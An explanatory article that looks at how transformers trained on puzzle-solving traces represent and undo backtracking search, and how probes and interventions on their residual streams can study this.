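# Backtracking in the solution traces of transformers that solve constraint puzzles, and how to study it from their internal representations

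## Backtracking search and the parts of a transformer

Backtracking solves puzzles by trial and error. The solver guesses a value and works out what follows. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver withdraws it, along with everything derived from it, and tries another. Computer programs have searched this way since the early 1960s. More recently, researchers have trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to write out this kind of search. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) describes a transformer that solves about 99% of random Sudoku puzzles by producing a trace, a sequence of tokens that records each step of the solution, including failed attempts.

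A solution trace shows that the transformer backtracked, but not whether its internal vectors represent the state of the puzzle, what happens to that representation when a guess fails, or whether the transformer uses it. Puzzles are unusually well suited to studying these questions because a short program can compute the actual state at every step, and researchers can check what they decode from the vectors against it.

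### Constraint puzzles and Sudoku

Solving a constraint puzzle means assigning each variable a value so that every rule holds. In Sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells of a nine-by-nine grid and the values are the digits 1 to 9. Some cells are already filled (the clues), and the solver must fill the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit exactly once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) calls these 27 rows, columns and boxes substructures. Each cell belongs to three substructures and shares at least one of them with 20 other cells.

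A candidate for an empty cell is a digit that does not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box. If the row holds 1, 4 and 6, the column holds 2 and 9, and the box holds 3, 7 and 8, only 5 remains. A cell like this, with exactly one candidate, is called a naked single. A hidden single is slightly harder to spot because the cell may have several candidates. If a cell could take 2, 5 or 9, but no other empty cell in its column could take 9, the 9 has to go in that cell because every column must contain a 9.

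Both deductions are forced moves. Each one removes a candidate from other cells and so may force further moves, a chain reaction called constraint propagation. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) presents a well-known solver built on these two deductions. They are enough to solve an easy puzzle, but on a hard one they left 61 cells undecided, with about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations of the remaining candidates.

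At that point the solver has to guess. Norvig's program picks a cell with as few candidates as possible, because a guess between two values is wrong about half the time, compared with six times in seven for a guess among seven. It then propagates the guess as if it were a clue. If the guess was wrong, propagation may eventually produce a contradiction, meaning that a cell has no candidate left or a digit has no possible place left in some substructure. The program then goes back and tries the next candidate. Propagation still fills most of the cells, since every guess settles many others. In the hard puzzle with 61 open cells, the program guessed in only nine.

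A dead end is a position from which no solution can be reached. A contradiction is a dead end where the failure is already visible. A bad guess puts the board at a dead end immediately, but the contradiction may appear only many placements later.

### A four-clause puzzle

Sudoku is too large to follow by hand through a whole trace. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, offers much smaller puzzles of the same kind. Its variables take only the values 1 (yes) and 0 (no), and its rules are clauses, lists of conditions joined by "or" of which at least one must hold. Here is a puzzle with three variables, a, b and c:

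1. (not a or b)
2. (not a or not b)
3. (a or c)
4. (b or not c)

A solver can find contradictions and forced values by counting, for each clause, the conditions that the placements so far have not made false. If the count is zero, the clause fails and the position is a contradiction. If the count is one, the remaining condition must hold, which forces a value for its variable if that variable is still open. This deduction is called unit propagation and corresponds to the naked single in Sudoku. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) write the count as a dot product of two vectors, one marking the conditions in the clause and the other marking the conditions not yet false.

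At the start every clause has a count of two, so no clause forces a value and the solver must guess. Guessing a=1 makes "not a" false, which leaves only b in the first clause and forces b=1. The second clause then has no literals left, so the solver withdraws both values and tries a=0. This satisfies the first two clauses and leaves only c in the third, which forces c=1. The fourth clause then forces b=1, and all four clauses hold.

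The contradiction already existed one step earlier. Once a was set to 1, the first clause required b=1 and the second required b=0, so b had no candidates left. This solver assigns the first forced value it finds, then detects the conflict when it checks the result.

Two special tokens turn this search into a trace. A push token opens a guess. A pop token withdraws the latest open guess and everything placed after it. The whole solution reads:

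`[push][a=1][b=1][pop][push][a=0][c=1][b=1][success]`

| Step | Token | Placements in force afterwards | Rejected so far | What the clauses do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[push]` | none | none | force nothing |
| 2 | `[a=1]` | a=1 | none | clause 1 forces b=1 |
| 3 | `[b=1]` | a=1, b=1 | none | clause 2 fails |
| 4 | `[pop]` | none | a=1 | force nothing |
| 5 | `[push]` | none | a=1 | force nothing |
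| 6 | `[a=0]` | a=0 | a=1 | clause 3 forces c=1 |
| 7 | `[c=1]` | a=0, c=1 | a=1 | clause 4 forces b=1 |
| 8 | `[b=1]` | a=0, b=1, c=1 | a=1 | all hold |
| 9 | `[success]` | a=0, b=1, c=1 | a=1 | all hold |

The second push is a convention of the trace format. Once a=1 has failed, a=0 is the only possibility left, so it is hardly a guess, but the trace still marks it as one. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku traces do the same when a solver moves on to the next candidate.

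The same puzzle also contains a dead end that is not immediately visible. If the solver had started with b=0, no clause would have failed at that point, and a and c would each have had one candidate left, 0. But a=0 and c=0 together violate the third clause, so the solver would have had to look at least one step ahead to detect the dead end when it guessed b=0.

### Which placements still count

An ordinary program can restore its earlier state when it withdraws a value. Norvig's solver copies its table of candidates before each guess and drops the copy if the guess fails. Other programs log each change so that they can undo it. A transformer that writes a trace can do neither, because its tokens only accumulate. After the pop in the example, the tokens for a=1 and b=1 remain unchanged in the model's context, the text it takes as input for the next step, although those values are no longer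 in force. The token for b=1 appears twice in the finished trace, once in a failed attempt and once in the answer.

The model therefore has to work out which placements still hold. Giannoulis and colleagues extract the answer from a finished trace by taking the last value written for each cell, which here correctly gives a=0, c=1 and b=1. This rule can fail partway through a trace. Just after a=0, the last value written for b is 1, but b is open, so a model that relied on the rule would treat a withdrawn deduction as a fact.

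When guesses are nested, each pop has to be matched to its push, as a closing bracket is matched to an opening one. If a trace opens one guess, makes some deductions, opens a second guess and then pops, the pop removes only the second guess, and the first guess and its deductions remain. Pan and colleagues constructed a transformer's weights by hand in a way that avoids this matching. The transformer gathers the current assignment only from the tokens after the most recent separator or backtrack token, which works as long as the trace writes out the surviving placements again after each pop.

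The board state is the set of placements in force at a given moment. A solver must also track which values have already failed. In the example, the board is empty at both push tokens, so the two board states are identical. At the first push, the solver may try either value of a, but by the second, a=1 has already failed and only a=0 is left. A model that tracked only the board state, even perfectly, could not tell the two pushes apart and might keep guessing a=1 forever.

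The search state is the board state together with the list of alternatives already tried and rejected. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, but also includes the values that propagation leaves open for each variable. If a model's vectors differ between the two pushes, the model may still be tracking the board correctly, because a correct record of the search would also differ there.

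### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model has one token for each of the 729 pairs of a cell and a digit, plus a few special tokens such as push and pop. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program that runs the model picks a token, in the simplest case the one with the highest logit, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights to give a high probability to the token that comes next in the training traces.

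The model has a vector for each position in the sequence. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token, combined with information about the token's position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself, but later layers can use whatever earlier layers add to it. In the Sudoku model, the stream is 576 numbers wide and runs through eight layers.

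Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them. In the four-clause trace, a head could use the pop token to find the guess that has just failed, while other heads collect the values that are still assigned. Pan and colleagues proved that a single head can also check all the clauses at once, detecting to any desired accuracy whether the current assignment breaks any of them.

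Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so when the model backtracks, it cannot update the residual stream at the first b=1 to mark that value as withdrawn. That stream stays as the model computed it when the value was in force. If the model keeps a correct board after backtracking, it has to build it at later positions by discounting what it reads from earlier ones.

The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons computes a number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. For example, a neuron could be active only when a particular clause fails, and its vector could raise the logit of the pop token.

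After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the current position into logits. The logit lens applies the unembedding (and usually the normalisation step before it) to the stream after an intermediate layer, to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. At the second push, one could follow the logits of a=1 and a=0 from layer to layer and find where the logit of a=0 becomes the higher of the two. Early layers may store information in a form that the unembedding does not convert well, so an unclear reading there is weak evidence that the information is missing. The tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes alongside the logit lens, learns a separate conversion for each layer.

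### Reading and changing the internal vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a chosen fact, such as "b=1 is in force", from the residual stream. It usually estimates the probability that the fact holds as σ(w·x + k), where x is the residual stream vector, w and k are a learned direction and offset, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. High accuracy on traces outside the training data shows that the stream contains the fact in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

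Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in part of an internal vector. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, then repeats one of the runs with that part taken from the other, and measures how the output changes. If a patch from a run in which a=0 had failed made the model guess a=1 at the second push, the patched part would carry information about the rejected guess.

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as a head or a neuron, or replaces that contribution with its average over many inputs. If ablating one head made the model repeat failed guesses, but ablating other heads did not, the model's memory of those guesses would depend on that head.

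Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction, called the steering vector, to the residual stream as the model generates. For instance, it might make the model backtrack more often. If steering works, it shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering.

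## Why a trace contains backtracking and how to classify each retreat

Probing, patching and ablation all involve comparing positions across many traces. In a study of backtracking, the most interesting positions are the retreats, where a model withdraws a guess or writes that it is going back. Two retreats can consist of the same tokens but have different causes. One may follow a guess that no solver could have avoided, and another may follow the model's own false deduction. If a probe were trained on a mixture of the two, its accuracy would be hard to interpret, so sorting the retreats by cause first helps.

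### Four causes of a retreat

In the simplest case, the model imitates a solver that guessed because it could deduce nothing more, then withdrew the guess when it failed. A model trained to predict the next token of that solver's traces will do the same. The pop in the four-clause puzzle is an example, because no clause forced a value at the start and a=1 was as reasonable a first guess as a=0.

A model may also backtrack to correct its own mistake. Suppose it has correctly guessed a=0 in the same puzzle, then writes c=0, although the third clause forces c=1. The third clause now fails, and the model writes a pop. The pop withdraws a=0 as well as c=0, because a pop always goes back to the latest open guess. If a=1 has already failed, both values of a now count as rejected, and the model wrongly treats the puzzle as unsolvable. A false deduction before the first guess is worse, because there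 is no push to go back to.

Sometimes a model redoes correct work and gets the same result, as general reasoning models do when they check an answer and repeat it. A depth-first solver never tries the same value twice at the same point, so copying its traces does not explain this behaviour.

Finally, a model may write words of doubt without changing its approach. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model had to make 194 from 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8. It multiplied 2 by 14, added 45, 17 and 8 to get 98, and wrote that it needed a different combination. Three attempts later, it multiplied 14 by 2, added the same three numbers in the same order, and got 98 again.

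A trace can also contain the wording of a check without a real check. Cai and colleagues trained another model on traces deliberately paired with the wrong puzzles. One of its outputs withdraws a step, reaches 933 and includes a statement that this matches the problem, but the expression then given as the answer uses the number 36 twice and equals −1377.

### Replaying the trace in an exact solver

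A short program can classify most retreats by replaying the trace. It needs the puzzle, the trace, the rules of the solver that generated the training traces, and an exact solver, which always finds a solution if one exists. The program reads the tokens in order and keeps a stack of boards. It saves a copy of the current board at each push, adds the value at each placement, and restores the last saved copy at each pop. It also checks whether the rules force each placement that is not a guess.

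Pan and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their SAT-solving transformers, testing whether every token was a legal step of the search procedure. The check accepts any legal order of guesses and deductions, so a model does not have to reproduce one particular trace. In one test, the puzzles had 11 to 15 variables and came from a different distribution than the training puzzles. The model correctly judged whether a solution existed for 99.8% of them, but only 86.1% of its traces were legal throughout. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the retreats before it were sound.

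For each retreat, the program then answers four questions.

1. **Was a deduction still available at the guess?** The program applies the training solver's rules to the board just before the guess. If they would still have placed a value, the model guessed too early.
2. **Was a contradiction visible at the retreat?** The program checks the board for one and notes how many tokens earlier it first appeared. In the four-clause trace a delay of one token is normal, because the solver writes b=1 before it pops.
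3. **Was the branch really a dead end?** The exact solver runs twice, from the board just after the guess and from the board just before the retreat. If the earlier board has no solution, the guess was wrong. If only the later board has none, a subsequent step spoiled a good guess, and the program can find that step by testing the boards in between.
4. **Did the next attempt differ?** The program compares it with every attempt already rejected from the same position, not only the latest. In the 194 example, a comparison with the previous attempt alone would have missed the repetition.

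The first question only makes sense relative to a particular solver. Giannoulis and colleagues used naked and hidden singles, so their solver guesses on boards where one with more advanced rules could still deduce something. In a Sudoku training trace from Cai and colleagues, the solver works through the cells in reading order. It begins by trying a 3 in the first cell, which has four candidates, even though the third cell in the same row could only take a 6. A model that guessed here would be imitating its solver faithfully, despite the available deduction.

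Answering the third question takes little computation for small puzzles. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so a board is at a dead end precisely when one of its placements differs from that solution. Countdown can have several solutions, but *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) counts only 1,152 search paths for a game with four numbers, so a program can try them all. The program should treat 2 × 14 and 14 × 2 as the same move, or it will count repeated attempts as new ones.

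Together, the answers point to a cause:

| Cause | Deduction left at the guess? | Contradiction at the retreat? | Dead end? | Next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a solver whose rules ran out | no | yes | from the guess onwards | a new value |
| Correcting its own mistake | yes, or a later step was false | usually | from the mistaken step onwards | a new value |
| Re-checking something right | either | no | no | the same value |
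| Doubt in words only | either | either | either | a rejected attempt again, or nothing withdrawn |

Some retreats fit none of these rows. A model may leave a dead end before any contradiction is visible, or abandon a board that still has a solution and try a different value. A solver that retreats only at contradictions does neither, so these cases should be counted separately.

The replay shows the circumstances of a retreat but not what happened inside the model. Two models could produce the same trace for different reasons. One might write a pop because it detected a violated clause, and the other because failed branches in its training data tended to be about that long.

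In some formats the model also chooses how far to go back. *Search, Fail, Recover*, by Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), grades these retreats with a program that checks each step. A retreat is invalid if it names a step that does not exist or the step where the model already is. It is only valid if it goes to an earlier step without a confirmed need, for example when every step so far was correct. It is correct if the model leaves a wrong step for a right one, and perfect if it also returns to the last right step before the error, which keeps all the right steps. With push and pop tokens the destination is fixed, and the model chooses only when to retreat.

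### From polished solutions to written search

Whether a model backtracks depends first on its training traces. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a Sudoku transformer on traces with no failed branches. Their solver never guessed and used only seven strategies known to human players. It could finish 1.9 million of about 3 million puzzles, and they kept only those. Each trace recorded placements in the order the solver found them. It omitted the intermediate reasoning, including the work of the five strategies that only eliminate candidates.

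A model that filled the cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2% of the puzzles, while one trained on the solver's order solved 87.18%. When the solver chose each cell for the second model, it got 99.02% of the cells right, so most of its difficulty lay in finding a cell whose value it could already work out. Beam search, which kept the five most probable partial traces at each step, raised the share of solved puzzles to 94.21%. This gives some protection against a bad step, but it is the decoding program that drops the failing trace, and the model itself never takes back a step.

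Shah and colleagues concluded that training data need not contain the whole search. Their evidence supports this for puzzles that seven deduction strategies can solve. Giannoulis and colleagues reported that the same model's accuracy was 67.16% on the unfiltered dataset.

In the same year, *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach on Countdown. It trained a transformer on half a million searches written out as text, with every failure and return included. The searches followed 12 simple strategies, and only about 57% reached the target. This transformer solved 51.27% of new puzzles, while one trained only on the shortest correct solutions solved 25.73%, even though it had seen 500,000 correct solutions and the first had seen about 285,000.

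Giannoulis and colleagues applied written search to Sudoku. Their solver fills every cell it can using naked and hidden singles, then writes a token to mark that these rules can't fill any more. It then writes a token for the number of open guesses, writes the guess itself, and goes back to deducing. When it reaches a contradiction, it writes a dead-end token and tries another value in the same cell. The resulting model has 42 million parameters and solved 98.9% of both the random puzzles and the unfiltered dataset.

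Several deductions are often available at once, and a standard trace would present one of them as the only right continuation. Giannoulis and colleagues instead counted every valid next move as a target. If S is the set of valid moves and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to move i, the loss at that step is

−Σ_{i∈S} log pᵢ.

This sum is smallest when the model divides its probability equally among the moves in S. With four forced placements, for example, each should get a probability of 0.25. The model learned the deduction rules much faster this way than with a single target per step. When the model has to guess, however, the targets are all the permitted candidates, so the loss treats the right one the same as the wrong ones.

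### One guess is usually enough

Giannoulis and colleagues then asked how to make the guesses better. About 99.8% of their random puzzles have at least one of what they call a backdoor, a placement after which naked and hidden singles alone complete the grid. A backdoor has to be correct, but many correct placements are not backdoors because they do not lead to enough further deductions.

For this experiment, the researchers changed the procedure so that the model deduces what it can, samples one guess and deduces again. If the grid remains unsolved, the model starts over with no record of the failed guess. The training traces contain only guesses that worked. If the model gives the backdoors a total probability of P, it needs 1/P attempts on average, and the researchers used 1/P as the loss for the guess. This loss does not require the model to give every backdoor a high probability. A model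 that put 0.9 on one backdoor and almost nothing on another would need only about 1.1 attempts, but the loss used for deductions, a sum of logarithms, would penalise it heavily for the second backdoor's low probability.

The median number of guesses was 1.5 with the new loss and 2.2 with the sum of logarithms. A hypothetical player who knew the whole solution, but not which cells were backdoors, would have needed a median of 2.3 guesses. The new procedure solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and the model that imitated nested guesses and retreats solved 98.9%.

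Giannoulis and colleagues' explanation is that next-token training on a failed guess teaches the model to make it. A trace that contains a wrong guess, its consequences and a retreat trains the model to predict all three, whereas a trace without failures trains it to make only guesses that work. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect, because the better model also restarts as often as necessary, samples its guesses instead of taking the most probable one, and predicts the whole grid before guessing, using a scratchpad of 81 extra tokens, one per cell. Any of these could account for part of the 0.9 points.

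The better solver is less useful for research on backtracking because it never has two guesses open at once and has no list of rejected guesses to store. Studying how a transformer keeps track of a search requires the model that imitates failures.

### What a model copies from the solver

Qin and colleagues tested how closely the retreats follow the training solver. They trained small transformers either on depth-first traces or on only the correct paths from those traces. The models trained on correct paths cannot backtrack, so they generated many independent solutions per puzzle, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of these was right. With the same amount of computation, the models trained on correct paths beat the backtracking models on Countdown but lost to them on Sudoku, where the search goes much deeper. This is compatible with the result of Gandhi and colleagues,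 who compared models on a single trace per puzzle.

On Countdown, the backtracking model visited more wrong end points on puzzles where the solver had visited more. It copied the solver's wrong turns along with its successes. Larger models did no better, since the solver's traces reached the target only 57% of the time. The models trained on correct paths found most solutions in fewer than ten attempts, including many that had taken the solver far more.

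Reinforcement learning made the backtracking model imitate the solver less closely. In this training, the model generates its own traces, and those that earn a reward become more probable. Afterwards, the model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles, more than the solver it had learned from, and the puzzles it could solve within a given number of mistakes overlapped less with the solver's. Its retreats can no longer all count as copies of the solver's, so replaying the traces matters more after reinforcement learning than before.

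Another way to help a model outperform the solver it learned from is to give it the first steps of a correct solution as a hint. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) does this with the Stream of Search model, which then often finds a solution even though it was not trained on traces that begin this way. The successful traces can serve as new training data, but according to the paper, training on them directly may change the weights so much that the model searches worse.

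### How much backtracking to put in the training data

Cai and colleagues varied the number of retreats directly. They fine-tuned general language models on traces with a fixed number of retreats, then applied reinforcement learning. For Countdown and Sudoku, they built the search tree with a depth-first solver, took the correct path through it and inserted the desired number of detours. Each detour enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision and continues correctly. In the third task, Arc-1D, the model must find the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved after training.

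| Task | Model | No retreats | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D | Llama3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
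| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the best number of retreats rises with task difficulty, from none for Arc-1D to one for Countdown and five or more for Sudoku. The Countdown result is the best supported, because all three models did best with one retreat. So did a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which solved 47.6% of puzzles with one retreat and 35.2% with none.

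The Sudoku figures show that some backtracking helps, but they are weak evidence about how much is best. The smaller Qwen model scored 14.4% with no retreats and zero with either one or ten, which looks more like failed training runs than an effect of the number of retreats. Llama's scores with one, five and ten retreats are within four points of each other.

Length may explain part of the Countdown result. In Cai and colleagues' token counts for the smaller Qwen model, the average trace grows from 109 tokens without retreats to 796 with one, so the first retreat came with much more room for calculation. The fall in performance from one retreat to three needs another explanation, because traces with three retreats average 745 tokens, slightly fewer than those with one.

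A retreat also has to fit its puzzle to be useful in training. When the researchers shuffled the traces so that each was paired with the wrong puzzle, reinforcement learning produced almost no improvement. In a separate test without inserted retreats, traces that fitted their puzzles but ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as correct ones on most tasks.

Beresnev and colleagues used the model's own failures as training data. In their system, Pyligent, the model explores from points along a correct solution, a checking program marks where it goes wrong, and each failed branch becomes an example of when to retreat and where to. In one task, the model must find its way through a graph but sees only the exits from its current position. Its success rate was 3.8% after training on correct paths and 76.5% after training with Pyligent. The share of perfect retreats rose from 23.2% to 47.7%.

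On 4×4 Sudoku the gain was smaller, from 65% to 82%, and failed branches in the data account for only part of it. A fresh copy of the model, trained once on everything the best version had collected, reached 69%. With more training on failed branches, the Pyligent models retreated better but usually solved fewer puzzles. This fits the explanation by Giannoulis and colleagues that going back to the right place and choosing well from there are separate skills, so practice at the first does not guarantee improvement in the second.

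### Designing traces for a study

Traces that make a strong solver may not be good material for studying one. Most importantly, the trace should not write out the information that the researcher hopes to find inside the model. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) prints a Stream of Search trace for a small Countdown puzzle, in which 2, 3 and 5 must make 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which fails because the 3 is left over. It then tries 3 + 10, misses the target, and goes back. The trace next states the remaining numbers, 3 and 10, and the operations so far, so a model can copy the restored state instead of reconstructing it.

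Pyligent goes further, because its program deletes the failed branch from the context at each retreat. Without a reminder the model may repeat the same mistake, so in some versions the program inserts a short summary of what failed. Either way, the model has no withdrawn placements to disregard. Push and pop tokens avoid both problems, since the failed placements stay in the context and nothing restates the board. The push token of Kniazev and Fijalkow is also the same at every depth, whereas the guess tokens of Giannoulis and colleagues indicate how many guesses are open.

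The number of tokens per move affects which positions a researcher can study. Shah and colleagues used three, for the row, the column and the digit. Giannoulis and colleagues used one, which shortened the traces by two thirds and sped up learning. With one token, every move corresponds to exactly one position, and the residual stream there has to determine both the cell and the digit. Three tokens let a researcher observe the model's choice of cell before its choice of digit, but the researcher has to decide at which of the three positions to expect a representation of the new board.

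The order of moves should be random wherever the rules allow several. If the solver always scans the grid in the same direction, the model can learn to predict the next cell from the last one, and perhaps even when a branch is about to end, without using the state of the board. Counting all valid moves as targets has a similar effect, because training then favors no particular order. Pan and colleagues also shuffled the variable names in their training puzzles, so that training covered every name the model might need. In Sudoku, swapping the digits throughout a puzzle has the same effect and leaves its logic unchanged.

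A length limit cuts off the traces with the most backtracking. Without guesses, a Sudoku trace in the format of Kniazev and Fijalkow takes 83 tokens, 81 for placements (including the clues) and two for markers. They cut traces off at 250 tokens, which leaves about 167 for guesses and failed branches and affects only 0.9% of the traces. In Countdown, a search with five numbers can run to 60,000 tokens, so Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers and a context of 4,096 tokens. A trace that breaks off mid-branch contains a guess whose outcome is unknown, so a study of retreats should leave that guess out.

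The researcher also chooses which tokens count towards the loss. Pan and colleagues counted only the solution, not the puzzle, since a model gains little from learning to predict random clues. Wrong guesses could likewise stay in the trace without counting towards the loss. The model would still see failed branches and learn to retreat from them, but it would not be trained directly to make the guesses that led there.

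Even in well-designed solver traces, the solver retreats only from guesses it had to make. To study how a model handles its own mistakes, a researcher has to collect them from traces the model generates, or insert a false deduction into a trace and let the model continue. Insertion gives more control, because the researcher knows which step is wrong and can put the same error at different depths or in branches of different lengths.

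## Training a probe for the board and testing whether the model uses it

If a trace keeps its failed placements and never restates the board, researchers have to look for the model's version of the board in the residual stream. They usually train a linear probe and then intervene on what it detects, but either step can give misleading results. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model is a good worked example because they give enough detail to check most of the argument.

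### The precedent in Othello

The method comes from work on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and capture discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games. The model saw each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules, yet the next move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

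Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% for linear probes on an untrained copy of the network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on the untrained copy. They concluded that the model represented the board, but nonlinearly.

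In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Either label can be worked out from the other if one knows whose turn it is, but this requires swapping the labels on every second move, which a linear probe cannot do.

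Nanda and colleagues also used their probe directions to edit the model's representation of the board. For example, they turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a direction to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

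### The Sudoku model and the anchor position

Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer has the same dimensions as the one Shah and colleagues used, with eight layers that each have eight attention heads and 3,456 MLP neurons. They trained it for six epochs on 2.7 million puzzles, with one trace per puzzle. They kept the ordinary next-token loss and left the clues out of it. Giannoulis and colleagues had instead counted every valid move as a target. On 150,000 test puzzles, Kniazev and Fijalkow's model fills 98.4% of cells correctly and solves 97.5% of grids.

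The solver that generated the traces works like Norvig's, but it places all naked singles before it looks for hidden ones. It chooses at random whenever it has a choice of cell, digit or order.

Kniazev and Fijalkow read from the special token that marks the end of the clues, which gives the probe a consistent position because every trace has exactly one. The token is the same in every puzzle, so almost all the differences between puzzles in the residual stream there must have come from the clues through attention. The model has not placed anything yet, so the correct board contains only the clues.

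They trained a separate set of probes on the stream after each layer, using 5,120 of 6,400 test puzzles for training and the other 1,280 for testing. Each yes-or-no probe has the usual form σ(w·x + k), where x is the stream at the anchor, w is a learned direction and k is an offset.

### Choosing what the probe should predict

Kniazev and Fijalkow tried three descriptions of the board.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy | Where |
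|---|---|---|---|
| The digit in a given cell | 81, each choosing among nine digits | about 0.8 | layers 4 to 7 |
| Whether a digit is a candidate for a given cell | 729 | 1.0 | layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a digit is present in a given substructure | 243 | 1.0 | middle layers to the last |

For candidates, a cell counts as correct only if the probes are right about all nine digits. For presence, a digit counts as correct only if the probes are right about whether it is present in each of the 27 substructures.

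The digit in each cell was the natural first thing to probe for after Othello. An accuracy of 0.8 is far above chance but surprisingly low, given that these digits appear in the clue tokens just before the anchor.

Shah and colleagues had already found some evidence that a Sudoku transformer might work with candidates. Each move in their traces names a cell before its digit, so they could append any empty cell to a partial solution and read off the digits with the highest logits. They took as many digits as their solver had candidates for that cell. These digits overlapped with the solver's candidates by 93% on average with 35 cells filled and by 99% with 75 filled. This shows that their model can find a cell's candidates once it is given the cell to fill. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes find the candidates of all 81 cells in a single vector, before the model has chosen a cell.

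### Why candidates are linear and digits are not

Take an empty cell and a digit d. Let r be 1 if d is already present in the cell's row and 0 if it is absent, and define c and b in the same way for the column and the box. The digit is a candidate only if all three are 0, so a program can test for it with the score

½ − (r + c + b).

The score is ½ if d is a candidate and −½ or lower if it is not. A linear probe computes this kind of weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. If three directions in the stream give r, c and b, a candidate probe only needs to add them with negative signs. The values along each direction must stay close to two levels. If "absent" sometimes gave −10 in the row direction and "present" gave only 0.1 in the column direction, the sum would miss the digit in the column.

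Kniazev and Fijalkow make the same argument, although they write "absent" where they must mean "present" in their sentence about when a digit cannot be a candidate.

Presence does not determine the digit in a cell, as two boards that differ in only four cells show:

| | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 4 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Board B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

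On both boards, rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the first two boxes all contain a 3 and a 5. All 243 presence facts are the same, so no calculation based on them, linear or nonlinear, can recover the digit in the first cell. The two boards also have the same candidates in every empty cell and the same ways of completing the grid, so the difference between them doesn't affect any later placement.

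This could explain why the model keeps presence and loses some of the detail about cells. The stream's size may also matter, since 576 dimensions have room for 243 perpendicular directions but not for 729. The probes may still reach 0.8 because, on a sparse grid, a filled cell's digit is often the only digit that appears in all three of its row, column and box. The result applies only to the anchor. At each clue's own position, the stream starts from a token that names the digit, and attention heads can still read it there.

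### What the angles between probes show

If each candidate probe is the sum of a row, a column and a box direction, probes for cells that share a row, column or box should point in similar directions. Suppose the row, column and box directions for a digit are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine of the angle between two cells' probes should then be 1/3 if the cells share one of the three, and 2/3 if they share two, such as a row and a box. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65 at layer 6.

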